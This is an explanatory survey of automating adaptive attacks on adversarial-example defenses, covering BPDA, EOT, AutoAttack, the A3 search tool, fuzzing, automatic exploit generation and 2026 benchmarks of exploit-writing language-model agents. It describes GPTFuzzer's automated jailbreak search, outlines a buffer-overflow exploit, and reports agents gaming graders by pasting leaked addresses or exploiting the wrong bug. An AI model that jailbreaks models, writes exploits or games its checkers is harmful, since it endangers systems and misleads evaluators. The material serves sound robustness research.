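# Automating the design of adaptive attacks on machine learning defenses

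## What an adaptive attack is and which of its steps could be automated

An adversarial example is an input deliberately and slightly changed so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. In the best-studied case, the model is an image classifier and the change is a faint pattern of noise that a person would not notice. Researchers have published hundreds of defenses, but many do not work. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective. These defenses had looked strong in their authors' own tests, often because the tests used attacks that ignored how the defense worked.

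An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defense under test. By 2020 nearly every new defense came with some adaptive evaluation, but these evaluations were not enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences and broke all of them. Good adaptive attacks are slow to build because an expert has to study the defense, work out why standard attacks fail on it, and keep trying attacks until one succeeds. Whether programs can take over this work depends largely on what the expert does at each step.

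### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

Let $f$ be a classifier that gives an image $x$ a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score, and let $y$ be the correct class. An image $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \arg\max_k f_k(x') \neq y .$$

The bound $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small. The most common measure of distance is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The field's main testbed is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The usual bound there is 8/255, which means the attacker may raise or lower each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

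The norm and the bound are part of the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The evaluation checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) includes a precise threat model and the assumption that the attacker knows how the defense works. In a white-box threat model, the attacker has the architecture, the weights and the defense. A black-box attacker can only query the model, or attack a copy and hope the attack also works on the original.

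Finding $x'$ is an optimization problem. The predicted class makes a poor objective, because it stays constant under most tiny changes and then jumps. So the attacker chooses a loss function $L$, a smoother quantity that should grow as the classifier gets closer to a mistake, and climbs it. The default is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step:

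$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

Every pixel moves by the full allowance in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ instead, usually from a random starting point:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\Pi$ is a projection that moves any image outside the bound to the nearest allowed one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the reference attack, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark.

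The usual score for a defense is its robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. This number depends on the attack as much as on the model. A stronger attack lowers it, so any measured value is only an upper bound on the model's true robustness. Mądry and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks of the same architecture, and a test using only FGSM would have favored the less robust one. The network trained on FGSM images classified 95.1% of FGSM images correctly but 0.0% of PGD images. The network trained on PGD images scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

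Training on attacked images in this way is called adversarial training. Carlini and colleagues sort most defenses into three common types. Some train the model to classify adversarial examples correctly, as Mądry and colleagues did. Others add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, so the attacker has to fool both the classifier and the detector with the same image. The rest purify the input, for instance by denoising the image before classification.

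Attacks on language models include jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce output that its safety training should make it refuse. A prompt injection is instructions that an attacker hides in data the model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, to override the user's instructions. Neither has a pixel bound or a correct label, so researchers mostly report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its stated goal. A stronger attack raises ASR and lowers robust accuracy. Someone also has to decide what counts as achieving the goal, which is harder for an answer that partly complies with a request than for a misclassified image.

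### Gradient masking and the two standard answers to it

PGD needs a gradient that leads toward adversarial examples. A defense can hide or distort that gradient, which makes gradient-based attacks fail without making the model more robust. This is called gradient masking, and it can happen by accident.

Cross-entropy alone can cause it. When a model assigns the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero, and at ordinary numerical precision it becomes exactly zero. Multiplying all of a model's raw class scores (its logits) by a large constant has this effect while leaving every decision unchanged. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore proposed a loss that is indifferent to scale, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

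$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}} = \frac{\max_{k \ne y} z_k \;-\; z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Rescaling the model changes the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. The choice of loss can matter enormously. One CIFAR-10 defense kept 89.48% robust accuracy against their improved version of PGD with cross-entropy, 0.49% when they switched to DLR, and nothing at all against a variant of DLR that aims at specific wrong classes.

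Other defenses mask gradients by construction. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine ICLR 2018 defenses that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially. Two of their techniques are now standard.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with components that have no usable derivative. Suppose the defense runs a non-differentiable denoiser $g$ before the classifier $f$. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which produces the output, and then a backward pass, which works out how each input value affected it. BPDA leaves the forward pass alone and substitutes something differentiable for $g$ in the backward pass. A denoiser returns nearly the same image that it received, so the identity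 function will often do:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})} .$$

The attacker takes the classifier's gradient at the denoised image and uses it as if it were the gradient at the original image. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack tends to need more steps. The substitution has to be made only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues replaced the component in the forward pass too, the attack failed completely on one defense and was many times weaker on another.

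Expectation over transformation (EOT) is for defenses that involve randomness, such as a random resizing of every image. A gradient from a single run reflects one random draw $r$, and the next run will use another. So the attacker averages over $n$ draws:

$$\frac{\nabla_x f_{r_1}(x) + \cdots + \nabla_x f_{r_n}(x)}{n} \;\approx\; \nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r[f_r(x)].$$

Croce and Hein use 20 gradients per step when they attack randomized defenses, which makes each step about twenty times as expensive.

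### AutoAttack, the non-adaptive baseline

Some of this knowledge can be built into a fixed set of attacks. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in the same 2020 paper, runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every defense, and counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, starting large and halving it when progress stalls; one uses cross-entropy and the other the targeted form of DLR. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. Square Attack uses random search instead of gradients, with a budget of 5,000 queries per image. Of 49 models with non-random defenses, all but one had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than originally reported, and 13 were more than 10 percentage points lower. The robust accuracy of the PGD-trained model of Mądry and colleagues fell only from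 47.04% to 44.04%. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses and do not claim that it is the strongest attack possible.

### How an expert breaks a new defense

Tramèr and colleagues wrote down their whole process for each of the thirteen defenses, including the early guesses. Carlini and colleagues later described the engineering side of the same job as a sequence of stages. Put together, the work goes roughly like this:

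1. **Read the paper and the code.** The expert looks for reasons why the defense might still be vulnerable. The code is often the better guide, since it shows what the defense does as opposed to what its authors had in mind.
2. **Get a working forward pass.** An image goes in, class scores come out, and they match the scores of the original implementation. With old libraries and thin documentation this can take a while.
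3. **Make it differentiable.** This is where BPDA and EOT come in. Sometimes deleting a component is enough. One of the thirteen defenses applied an exponential followed by a logarithm to its outputs, which mathematically does nothing but makes the gradients numerically unstable, and removing that step broke the defense.
4. **Choose a loss.** Cross-entropy is the starting point. A defense with a detector usually needs something else, because a higher loss has to mean a better chance of getting past the whole defense.
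5. **Run the attack.** A single FGSM step is a cheap check that the gradient is worth following. PGD comes next.
6. **Diagnose the failure and revise.** Some symptoms point to masked gradients: a one-step attack that does better than an iterative one, or an attack that cannot reach 100% success even with no limit on the perturbation. The expert then goes back to whichever earlier step seems to be at fault.

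Much of this work is trial and error. The expert gets the code to run, raises the number of steps, tries one replacement layer after another and compares losses from a known list, and can measure the result of each attempt. Diagnosis is harder to reduce to a list, because the expert needs a hypothesis about why the defense appears to work. Two cases from Tramèr and colleagues show how trial and error and diagnosis fit together.

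The k-Winners-Take-All defense sets all but the $k$ largest values in each layer of the network to zero. This is meant to destroy gradient information, because a tiny change to the image alters which values survive and makes the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues began by trial and error, running PGD for 400 steps where the original evaluation had used 20 to 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and adversarial examples seemed to turn up by chance. They then plotted the loss close to a clean image and found small flat plateaus with sudden jumps between them, so a gradient reflects only the plateau it is computed on. They hypothesized that the average slope over a wider neighbourhood would still be informative, and estimated it from 20,000 random perturbations at each step. Robust accuracy fell from a claimed 13.1% to 0% for the basic model, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the version with adversarial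 training.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on an adversarially trained model from the same defense paper and reduced its robust accuracy to 18.50%, with most of the drop coming from the gradient-free Square Attack. The comparison is rough, since they cite an original claim of 52.4% and may have attacked a different version. Still, a fixed attack removed much of the claimed robustness, and a tailored one removed the rest. In hindsight, the successful tailored attack was also a familiar idea (averaging) with an unusually large sample. A program that tried enough settings might have found it without plotting the loss.

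The other case is less friendly to blind search. A detector from a paper titled *The Odds are Odd* rests on the assumption that adversarial examples are unusually sensitive to noise. It compares the logits $z$ with and without random noise $\delta$, and rejects an image if the following sum is too large for any class $i$ other than the predicted class $y$:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z(x+\delta)_i - z(x+\delta)_y\big]}_{s_1} \;+\; \underbrace{z(x)_y - z(x)_i}_{s_2}.$$

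The defense's original evaluation included PGD combined with EOT, and the detector held up well. Tramèr and colleagues found out why by splitting the statistic into its two terms. $s_1$ is large when noise tends to flip the prediction, and $s_2$ is large when the model is overconfident. PGD pushes confidence as high as it can, which inflates $s_2$. Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation stop at the boundary between classes, where noise easily flips the prediction, which inflates $s_1$. Adding EOT to PGD lowers $s_1$ but not $s_2$. A successful attack would have to keep both terms in their normal range.

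That analysis suggested a new objective. They picked an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimize $\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$, which makes the adversarial image's logits resemble those of a normal image. The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When they applied EOT to this objective, the detector caught none. More steps or samples with the old loss would probably not have achieved this, because that loss rewarded what the detector looks for.

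Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their thirteen cases that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. But they also reported that they had needed only techniques well known in the literature, which is more encouraging for automation than their conclusion. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), Yao, Bielik and colleagues observed that experts mostly change an existing attack in three ways: they tune its parameters, replace network components that get in the way, or replace the loss. A program can try all of these and measure the results, and Yao and colleagues built a search tool that does so. They left the invention of new attacks to people, but some of what people invent can later be automated. Matching the logits of an ordinary image took insight in 2020, and a year later it was one of the losses their program could try.

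## Fuzzing and automatic exploit generation as precedents

Software security faced a similar problem long before machine learning did. Experts found flaws in programs and worked out how to exploit them, all by hand. Since the late 1980s, researchers have automated more and more of this work, starting with the easiest part, which is making software crash.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) got the idea for *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* when one of them logged in from home on a stormy night and telephone line noise in his commands kept crashing basic system programs. They wrote a program called fuzz that generated random characters, and fed its output to 88 Unix programs. After each run, a script checked for the memory dump that Unix writes when a program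 crashes. On the six systems they tested broadly, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs crashed or hung.

The method needs no knowledge of the target, but most programs expect input in some format and reject random characters at the first check, so the code behind that check never runs. Zalewski (2014), in *implementation porn for the morbidly curious*, described how his fuzzer, American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), gets further. AFL inserts a few instructions at every branch point of the target to record each jump, or edge, from one block of code to the next. It then takes an input from its store, changes it slightly, for instance by flipping some bits, and runs the program on it. If the run used a new edge, or repeated a known edge a clearly different number of times, AFL stores the changed input and later builds on it. Otherwise it discards the changed input. This is called coverage-guided fuzzing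 because the edges reached so far measure how much of the program the tests have covered.

AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz* compares this with blind mutation on GNU patch, a program that applies a list of edits to a file. Both started from a dummy text file that reached 163 edges. With a comparable number of runs, blind mutation reached 265 edges and AFL reached 2,597. The best blind input contained the first four bytes of a valid edit list, while AFL built a list with four complete edits without any description of the format. This is good evidence that coverage helps a search get deep into a program. The evidence that it finds bugs is weaker, since in a second, more restricted test, AFL found one crash and the other methods found none. AFL still became one of the most widely used fuzzers, although Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Dissecting American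 Fuzzy Lop* that many of its design choices had never been tested.

### From a crash to a working exploit

A crash shows that a program has a bug, but an attacker needs an exploit, an input that uses the bug to do something useful to them, such as running code of their choice. In *AEG*, Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011) built the first system that took a program and automatically produced a working exploit for it.

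One of their examples is iwconfig, a Linux tool for wireless settings that runs with administrator rights. As the source code that Avgerinos and colleagues printed shows, it copies the name of a network interface from the command line into a 32-byte buffer without checking the length. Further along in memory is the return address, which tells the processor where to continue when the current function ends. Slightly simplified, the route to an exploit goes like this:

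1. Run the program on unknowns. AEG treats the input as unknown bytes $b_1, b_2, \dots$ and tracks what the program does with them, which is called symbolic execution. Each branch that depends on the input adds a condition. Here the copying stops at the first zero byte, so a path that copies $n$ bytes requires all $n$ of them to be non-zero.
2. Look for a violation. On any path with $n > 32$, the program writes past the end of the buffer.
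3. Measure the memory layout. AEG runs the real program on an overflowing input and reads off the buffer's address $A$ and the distance $d$ from the start of the buffer to the return address.
4. Write down what an exploit needs. The buffer has to start with $s$, a piece of machine code that opens a command shell, and the return address has to point to it.
5. Solve for the input. A constraint solver looks for bytes that satisfy everything at once:

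$$\underbrace{b_1,\dots,b_n \neq 0}_{\text{the path reaches the bug}} \;\wedge\; \underbrace{(b_1,\dots,b_k)=s \;\wedge\; (b_{d+1},\dots,b_{d+4})=A}_{\text{the exploit works}}$$

6. Try it. If a shell opens, the exploit is real.

On 14 open-source projects, AEG produced 16 exploits, two of them for previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Automatic Exploit Generation* (Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, 2014) explains that the method has trouble with larger programs because each new branch can double the number of paths. Thirty branches can produce about a billion paths. To make the search manageable, AEG explored only inputs that were likely to be exploitable, such as very long ones, and ranked the paths.

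Defenses are the other difficulty. Modern systems load programs at random addresses (address space layout randomization, or ASLR), so the address $A$ from step 3 is wrong on the next run. Heelan, who had worked on the same combination of path and exploit conditions since 2009, judged in *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters* that it works on poorly protected devices but is not a realistic way to produce exploits for most real software.

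### DARPA's two competitions

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has publicly tested the state of the art twice. In the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016, seven fully automatic systems attacked one another's software and patched their own. To prove an exploit, a system had to force specified values into two processor registers or read four bytes from a secret region of memory. Mayhem won the $2 million first prize. It came from a company co-founded by Brumley and Avgerinos, who had also co-written AEG. The programs they attacked were artificial, though, and ran on a stripped-down operating system with seven system calls. Mayhem then finished last against 14 human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference.

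The AI Cyber Challenge moved to real open-source projects and let the systems use language models. For the final in August 2025, the organizers planted 70 vulnerabilities. The seven finalists together found 54 of them (77%, up from 37% at the semifinal a year earlier) and patched 43. They also found 18 real vulnerabilities already in the code. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. The contest rewarded finding and repairing bugs, so it provided little evidence about whether language models could write exploits for more complex bugs, as AEG had done for simple ones.

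### Agents that write exploits

Two benchmarks from May 2026 test this. In both, a language-model agent receives a known, patched vulnerability and has to exploit it. The agent is a language model that runs tools and code in a loop and acts on the results.

*ExploitGym*, by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, contains 898 vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 193 in the Linux kernel and 185 in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. An agent gets the source code, a description of the bug and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to capture a flag, a secret string that it can read only by running code with rights it should not have. The standard defenses are off in the main runs.

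*ExploitBench*, by Lee and Brumley (2026), used only 41 vulnerabilities, all in V8, and left the defenses on. Brumley also co-wrote AEG. The benchmark records how far the agent gets through 16 capabilities in five tiers. The agent has to reach the faulty code, trigger the bug, gain some control over memory inside V8's sandbox (the walled-off region that holds JavaScript objects), extend that control beyond the sandbox, and finally take over execution. It sees the patch that fixed the bug and has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one tool call.

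| Model | ExploitGym: exploits without defenses (of 898) | Solved again with defenses on | ExploitBench: some control inside the sandbox (of 41) | ExploitBench: arbitrary code execution (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 35 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
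| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | – | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.7 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

The ExploitBench columns count a bug if the model succeeded in any of three runs. When GPT-5.5 ran inside OpenAI's own coding tool instead of the benchmark's plain loop, it achieved code execution on one bug. In both benchmarks, most models could make some progress on a bug, but very few could get past deployed defenses. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not publicly available, performed much better than the rest. For one bug, it carried out an exploit plan that Lee had once discussed with another expert and rejected as too complex to work reliably.

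These scores were out of date within months. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's new model, running without production safeguards, scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and the announcement does not define what the ExploitBench percentage counts. Because the model's training data might have included write-ups of old bugs, OpenAI also tested it on 20 V8 vulnerabilities from the previous three months. It scored 39.0% on these, although some of them may not allow code execution. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test on real software and hardware, reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 39% on hard ones, and zero at the highest level, Elite.

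### Four working parts

All these systems have the same four parts: a generator that proposes candidates, a feedback signal that helps choose what to try next, an oracle that confirms success, and a budget.

The generator has changed the most, from random characters to mutations, constraint solvers and language models. The original fuzz program used no feedback, AFL uses edge counts, and an agent can read whatever its debugger prints. AFL's mutations are nearly blind, so the experiment on GNU patch shows that better feedback can make up for a crude generator.

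An oracle has to be hard for the generator to fool, and this gets more difficult as generators improve. Random characters are unlikely to fake a crash, but agents look for shortcuts. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that contained a fixed memory address, which the agent had leaked or guessed once and then pasted in. None earned credit, because the grader reruns every submission three times with the memory rearranged and with new secret values. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but in 90 cases it had exploited a different vulnerability from the one in the task. A captured flag proves that the agent ran unauthorized code but doesn't show which bug it used, so they added a second agent as a judge. On 58 cases labeled by people, one judge model agreed with every label and another agreed with 56.

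What a failed attempt shows about a model depends on the budget. In a separate six-hour run on ExploitGym, Mythos Preview went from 127 exploits after two hours to 204 at the end and was still improving, while Opus 4.6 went from 15 to 16. On OpenAI's set of recent bugs, the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% with a limit of 300 turns and 11.5% when OpenAI relaxed the limits. A score is therefore hard to interpret without its budget, and comparing two models under one budget can favor the one that stops improving early.

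### The same parts in machine learning

Researchers began to adapt fuzzing to machine learning in 2017. The main obstacle was coverage. An ordinary program runs different code on different inputs, but an image classifier performs essentially the same operations on every image, so a single image covers nearly all the code.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) replaced code coverage with neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output has exceeded a threshold on at least one test input. Its generator starts from an ordinary image and changes it by following gradients, aiming both to activate a neuron that no test has activated yet and to make one network disagree with others trained for the same task. Disagreement also serves as the test oracle, because if the networks give different answers for the same image, at least one of them is wrong, and this can be known without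 labels.

*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) stayed closer to AFL. It mutates inputs at random and records the activations of a chosen layer. If these activations are far enough from all those already stored, the tool counts the input as new coverage and keeps it. The user supplies the oracle, such as a check for invalid numbers in the output or for disagreement between a network and a lower-precision copy.

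GPTFuzzer applied fuzzing to jailbreaks. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) started from jailbreak templates that people had written, had a language model rewrite, shorten or combine them, and inserted a harmful question into each. A trained classifier judged whether the target model had complied. GPTFuzzer guides its search by success instead of coverage. It keeps the templates that worked and builds more often on those whose descendants have done well, while still sometimes trying neglected ones. The paper reported success rates above 90% against ChatGPT and Llama 2. This feedback helps produce more jailbreaks, but it doesn't show which kinds the search has never tried.

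All three tools search for inputs. Automating adaptive attacks is closer to writing an exploit than to finding a crash, because the search is over the attacks themselves, including their loss functions, step rules and replacement layers.

### How far the analogy holds

The oracle carries over very well to image classifiers. A program can check in one forward pass whether the predicted class is wrong and whether the change stays within the bound, so a misclassified image is as easy to verify as a crash. Jailbreaks need a judge, which introduces the same kind of uncertainty that Wang and colleagues faced.

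Attacks on classifiers get better feedback than fuzzers do. The loss measures how close an input is to success, whereas edge counts only indicate that the program has done something new. But gradient masking removes this advantage, and adaptive attacks are most needed against defenses that mask gradients.

The analogy with fuzzing breaks down on coverage. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, found that test sets with higher neuron coverage exposed fewer failures and contained inputs that were less natural. Even a good measure of this kind would describe the inputs tried against a network, while evaluators need to know which attacks remain untried, and no accepted measure of that exists. Someone who runs AFL can at least list the code that no test has reached, which makes an unsuccessful search for bugs more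 informative than an unsuccessful search for attacks.

Repair also differs, because a developer who receives a crashing input can find the faulty lines, change them and rerun the input to confirm the fix. These fixes accumulate over time. When Miller, Koski and colleagues repeated the Unix study in 1995, every system they could compare had become noticeably more reliable, though failures were still common. Avgerinos and colleagues likewise justified exploit generation as a way to find the security-critical bugs so that developers can fix those first.

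Much of the value of fuzzing comes from the bugs that developers fix afterwards. An adversarial image does not point to a faulty line of code, so an automated attack on a machine learning defense often shows only that the defense does not work. The defender can retrain on such images, but the network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM images gained no protection against PGD, and even training on PGD images is only a partial repair.

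## Searching over attack components for a given defense

Yao and colleagues presented their search tool, Adaptive AutoAttack (A3), at NeurIPS 2021. A3 takes a defended model, assembles attacks from a library of known components, runs them, and returns the combination that fools the model on the most images. (A different method, from *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022), has the same abbreviation.)

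A3 automates three of the expert's six stages: making the model differentiable, choosing a loss and running the attack. Someone still has to supply a working forward pass. An expert would diagnose why an attack failed. A3 has no step for this and instead tries many other attacks and compares the results.

### What the search can build

The attacker is assumed to have full access to the model's implementation as it runs on an image, but not to know the training data or the training algorithm. An expert would often know both, but Yao and colleagues left them out because a program can't reliably recover them from the trained model.

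Every attack in the search space has two parts, a network transformation $t$ and an attack sequence $s$. The transformation turns the defended model $f$ into a surrogate that is easier to attack, and the sequence then runs on the surrogate:

$$x' = s(x, t(f)).$$

A3 computes $x'$ on the surrogate but counts it as a success only if it also fools $f$. A badly chosen transformation can therefore waste time but can't produce a false success.

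There are two kinds of transformation. Layer removal deletes an operation from the network, and A3 may try it on any operation whose input and output have the same dimensions, whatever that operation does. BPDA comes in three versions, which differ in what stands in for the operation in the backward pass:

- the identity function;
- a convolution with kernel size 1, which mixes the channels at each position and ignores neighbouring positions;
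- two convolutional layers with a simple non-linear function (ReLU) between them.

A3 trains the second and third substitutes to imitate the operation they replace. Removing a layer also changes the forward pass, and Athalye and colleagues had seen that make an attack fail. A3 has no rule for when removal is safe, so it tries both options and keeps what works.

Yao and colleagues define the attack sequences with a small grammar, in which each line is one way to build an attack $S$:

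```
S ::= S ; S                          run the second attack if the first fails
    | randomize S                    use a random start or random seed
    | EOT S, n                       average gradients over n random draws
    | repeat S, n                    run the attack n times
    | try S for n                    stop after n seconds
    | Attack with params with loss L
```

The last line is the base case, where `Attack` is one of eight published algorithms. Five are FGSM, PGD, FAB, Square Attack and APGD, which is AutoAttack's version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) looks for the smallest change that succeeds by weighing the loss against the size of the perturbation. DeepFool moves the image step by step towards the nearest boundary between classes. NES (natural evolution strategies) estimates the gradient from the model's outputs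 at many random points around the image instead of computing it directly.

Each algorithm has ranges for its parameters, such as 20 to 200 steps for PGD and 400 to 4,000 samples for NES. The library deliberately includes old and weak attacks because a weak attack sometimes gets past a detector that catches a strong one.

The loss $L$ has a grammar too. With $z_k$ for the model's score for class $k$ and $y$ for the correct class, the basic choices are:

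| Loss | What the attack tries to increase |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability |
| Hinge | $\max_{k\neq y} z_k - z_y$, the lead of the best wrong class |
| L1 | $-z_y$, which depends on the correct class alone |
| DLR | the hinge quantity divided by the gap between the first and third scores |
| Logit matching | similarity to the scores of an ordinary image from another class |

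Every loss except cross-entropy can use either logits or probabilities. Each can also be untargeted (any wrong class will do), targeted at one of the likeliest wrong classes, or the difference between the two. That makes 27 variants, not counting parameter settings. Some make little sense, such as DLR on probabilities, since the purpose of DLR is to cope with badly scaled logits. Yao and colleagues kept these variants in and relied on the search to weed them out. Composite Adversarial Attacks, a tool from the same period, mainly searched over the order of attacks and had no comparable choice of losses and transformations.

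### How the search works

With eight algorithms, their parameters, 27 losses and sequences of several attacks, trying everything is out of the question. A3 proceeds as follows:

1. **Choose a surrogate.** A3 runs a default attack, APGD with cross-entropy, on each possible version of the network. It tries BPDA at every place where it applies, then tries removing each removable layer, and keeps the version with the best score.
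2. **Set aside the broken images.** Only images that have survived the sequence so far stay in the pool. At the start, this is all of them.
3. **Try candidates on a small sample.** A3 draws 100 images from the pool and runs 64 candidate attacks on them, one after another, using the earlier results to choose the next candidate.
4. **Prune.** The better candidates go through to larger samples until one is left.
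5. **Add the winner to the sequence**, and return to step 2 until the sequence contains three attacks.

A3 builds the sequence greedily and never replaces an attack once it has chosen it. Each new attack only has to work on the images that the earlier ones failed on, so the search tends to select attacks that complement each other rather than three versions of the same strong one. A3 also fixes the surrogate after step 1. It tests transformations only with the default attack, so it can miss a transformation that helps only in combination with another attack or loss.

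### Scoring a candidate

In slightly simplified notation, the score of an attack $a$ on a set of images $D$ is

$$\text{score}(f,a,D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[\,c\big(f,a(x,f),x\big) - \lambda\, l_a(x)\Big].$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the attack fools the defended model within the perturbation limit and 0 otherwise. If the defense includes a detector, the image also has to get past it. The average of $c$ over the sample is the attack's success rate.

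The other term breaks ties between attacks with the same success rate. Many of the 64 candidates will tie, because on 100 images the rate can only change in steps of one percentage point. $l_a(x)$ is the cross-entropy loss that the attack reaches on image $x$, and it indicates how close a failed attempt came. An attacker wants this loss to be high, so given the minus sign in the published formula, $\lambda$ must be negative for near misses to count in an attack's favor. The paper allows any real $\lambda$.

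When no candidate breaks any of the remaining images, the selection depends only on the tie-breaker and is largely noise. This is why FGSM and DeepFool sometimes appear as the second or third attack in the sequences A3 produced. Yao and colleagues consider this acceptable because nothing else worked on those images either.

### Proposing candidates with a Tree of Parzen Estimators

To choose the next candidate, A3 uses a Tree of Parzen Estimators (TPE), a standard method for tuning the settings of machine learning systems. TPE divides the trials so far into a good group and the rest, according to their scores. It then estimates two probability densities over the settings $\theta$: $\ell(\theta)$ describes where the good trials lie and $g(\theta)$ where the others lie. The next candidate is one for which the ratio

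$$\frac{\ell(\theta)}{g(\theta)}$$

is large, so its settings are common among good trials and rare among bad ones. The "tree" is there because some settings exist only after another choice. The number of NES samples, for instance, matters only if the algorithm is NES.

In one run of 100 trials on an adversarially trained model, TPE proposed APGD 18 times and NES 7 times. APGD was doing well, while NES kept exceeding the time limit, which gives any attack a score of minus infinity.

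### Pruning by successive halving

A sample of 100 images gives a rough estimate of an attack's strength, and running all 64 candidates on the full test set of 10,000 images would be far too slow. A3 therefore uses successive halving, which spends little on each candidate at first and more on those that do well. Despite the name, A3 keeps a quarter of the candidates in each round, while the number of images doubles:

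| Round | Candidates | Images | Runs on single images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 100 | 6,400 |
| 2 | 16 | 200 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 4 | 400 | 1,600 |

The best of the last four joins the sequence. The total is 11,200 runs, compared with 640,000 for testing every candidate on every image.

The same arithmetic limits the search time. Let $n$ be the size of the first sample, $k$ the number of candidates, $m$ the number of attacks in the sequence, $N$ the size of the test set, and $T_c$ the time limit per image for a single attack. Each round has a quarter as many candidates and twice as many images as the one before, so it costs half as much. The search time $T_r$ then satisfies

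$$T_r \le m\Big(nk + \tfrac{1}{2}nk + \tfrac{1}{4}nk + \cdots\Big)T_c \le 2mnk\,T_c .$$

With $m=3$, $n=100$ and $k=64$, the bound on search time is $38{,}400\,T_c$. Running the finished sequence on the whole test set takes at most $T_a \le mN\,T_c = 30{,}000\,T_c$. Yao and colleagues round the search bound up to $40{,}000\,T_c$ and conclude that the search takes at most 4/3 of the time allowed for the attack.

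The bound leaves out the time needed to choose a surrogate, which they found to be short. It also compares the worst-case time of the search with that of the attack. Finished attacks usually take much less than their worst-case time, so in most of the experiments the search took more than twice as long as the attack it produced.

### The comparison with AutoAttack

Yao and colleagues ran A3 and AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR-10 models. They added BPDA to AutoAttack because its gradient attacks would otherwise have failed on every model with a non-differentiable component. A3's time limit for each attack was between 0.5 and 3 seconds per image, depending on the model. For defenses with a detector, robust accuracy counts only the images the detector lets through.

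On ten models, A3 lowered robust accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. The table lists these ten, along with five adversarially trained models for comparison.

| Defense | AutoAttack (%) | A3 (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on adversarial images | 6.17 | 3.04 | −3.13 |
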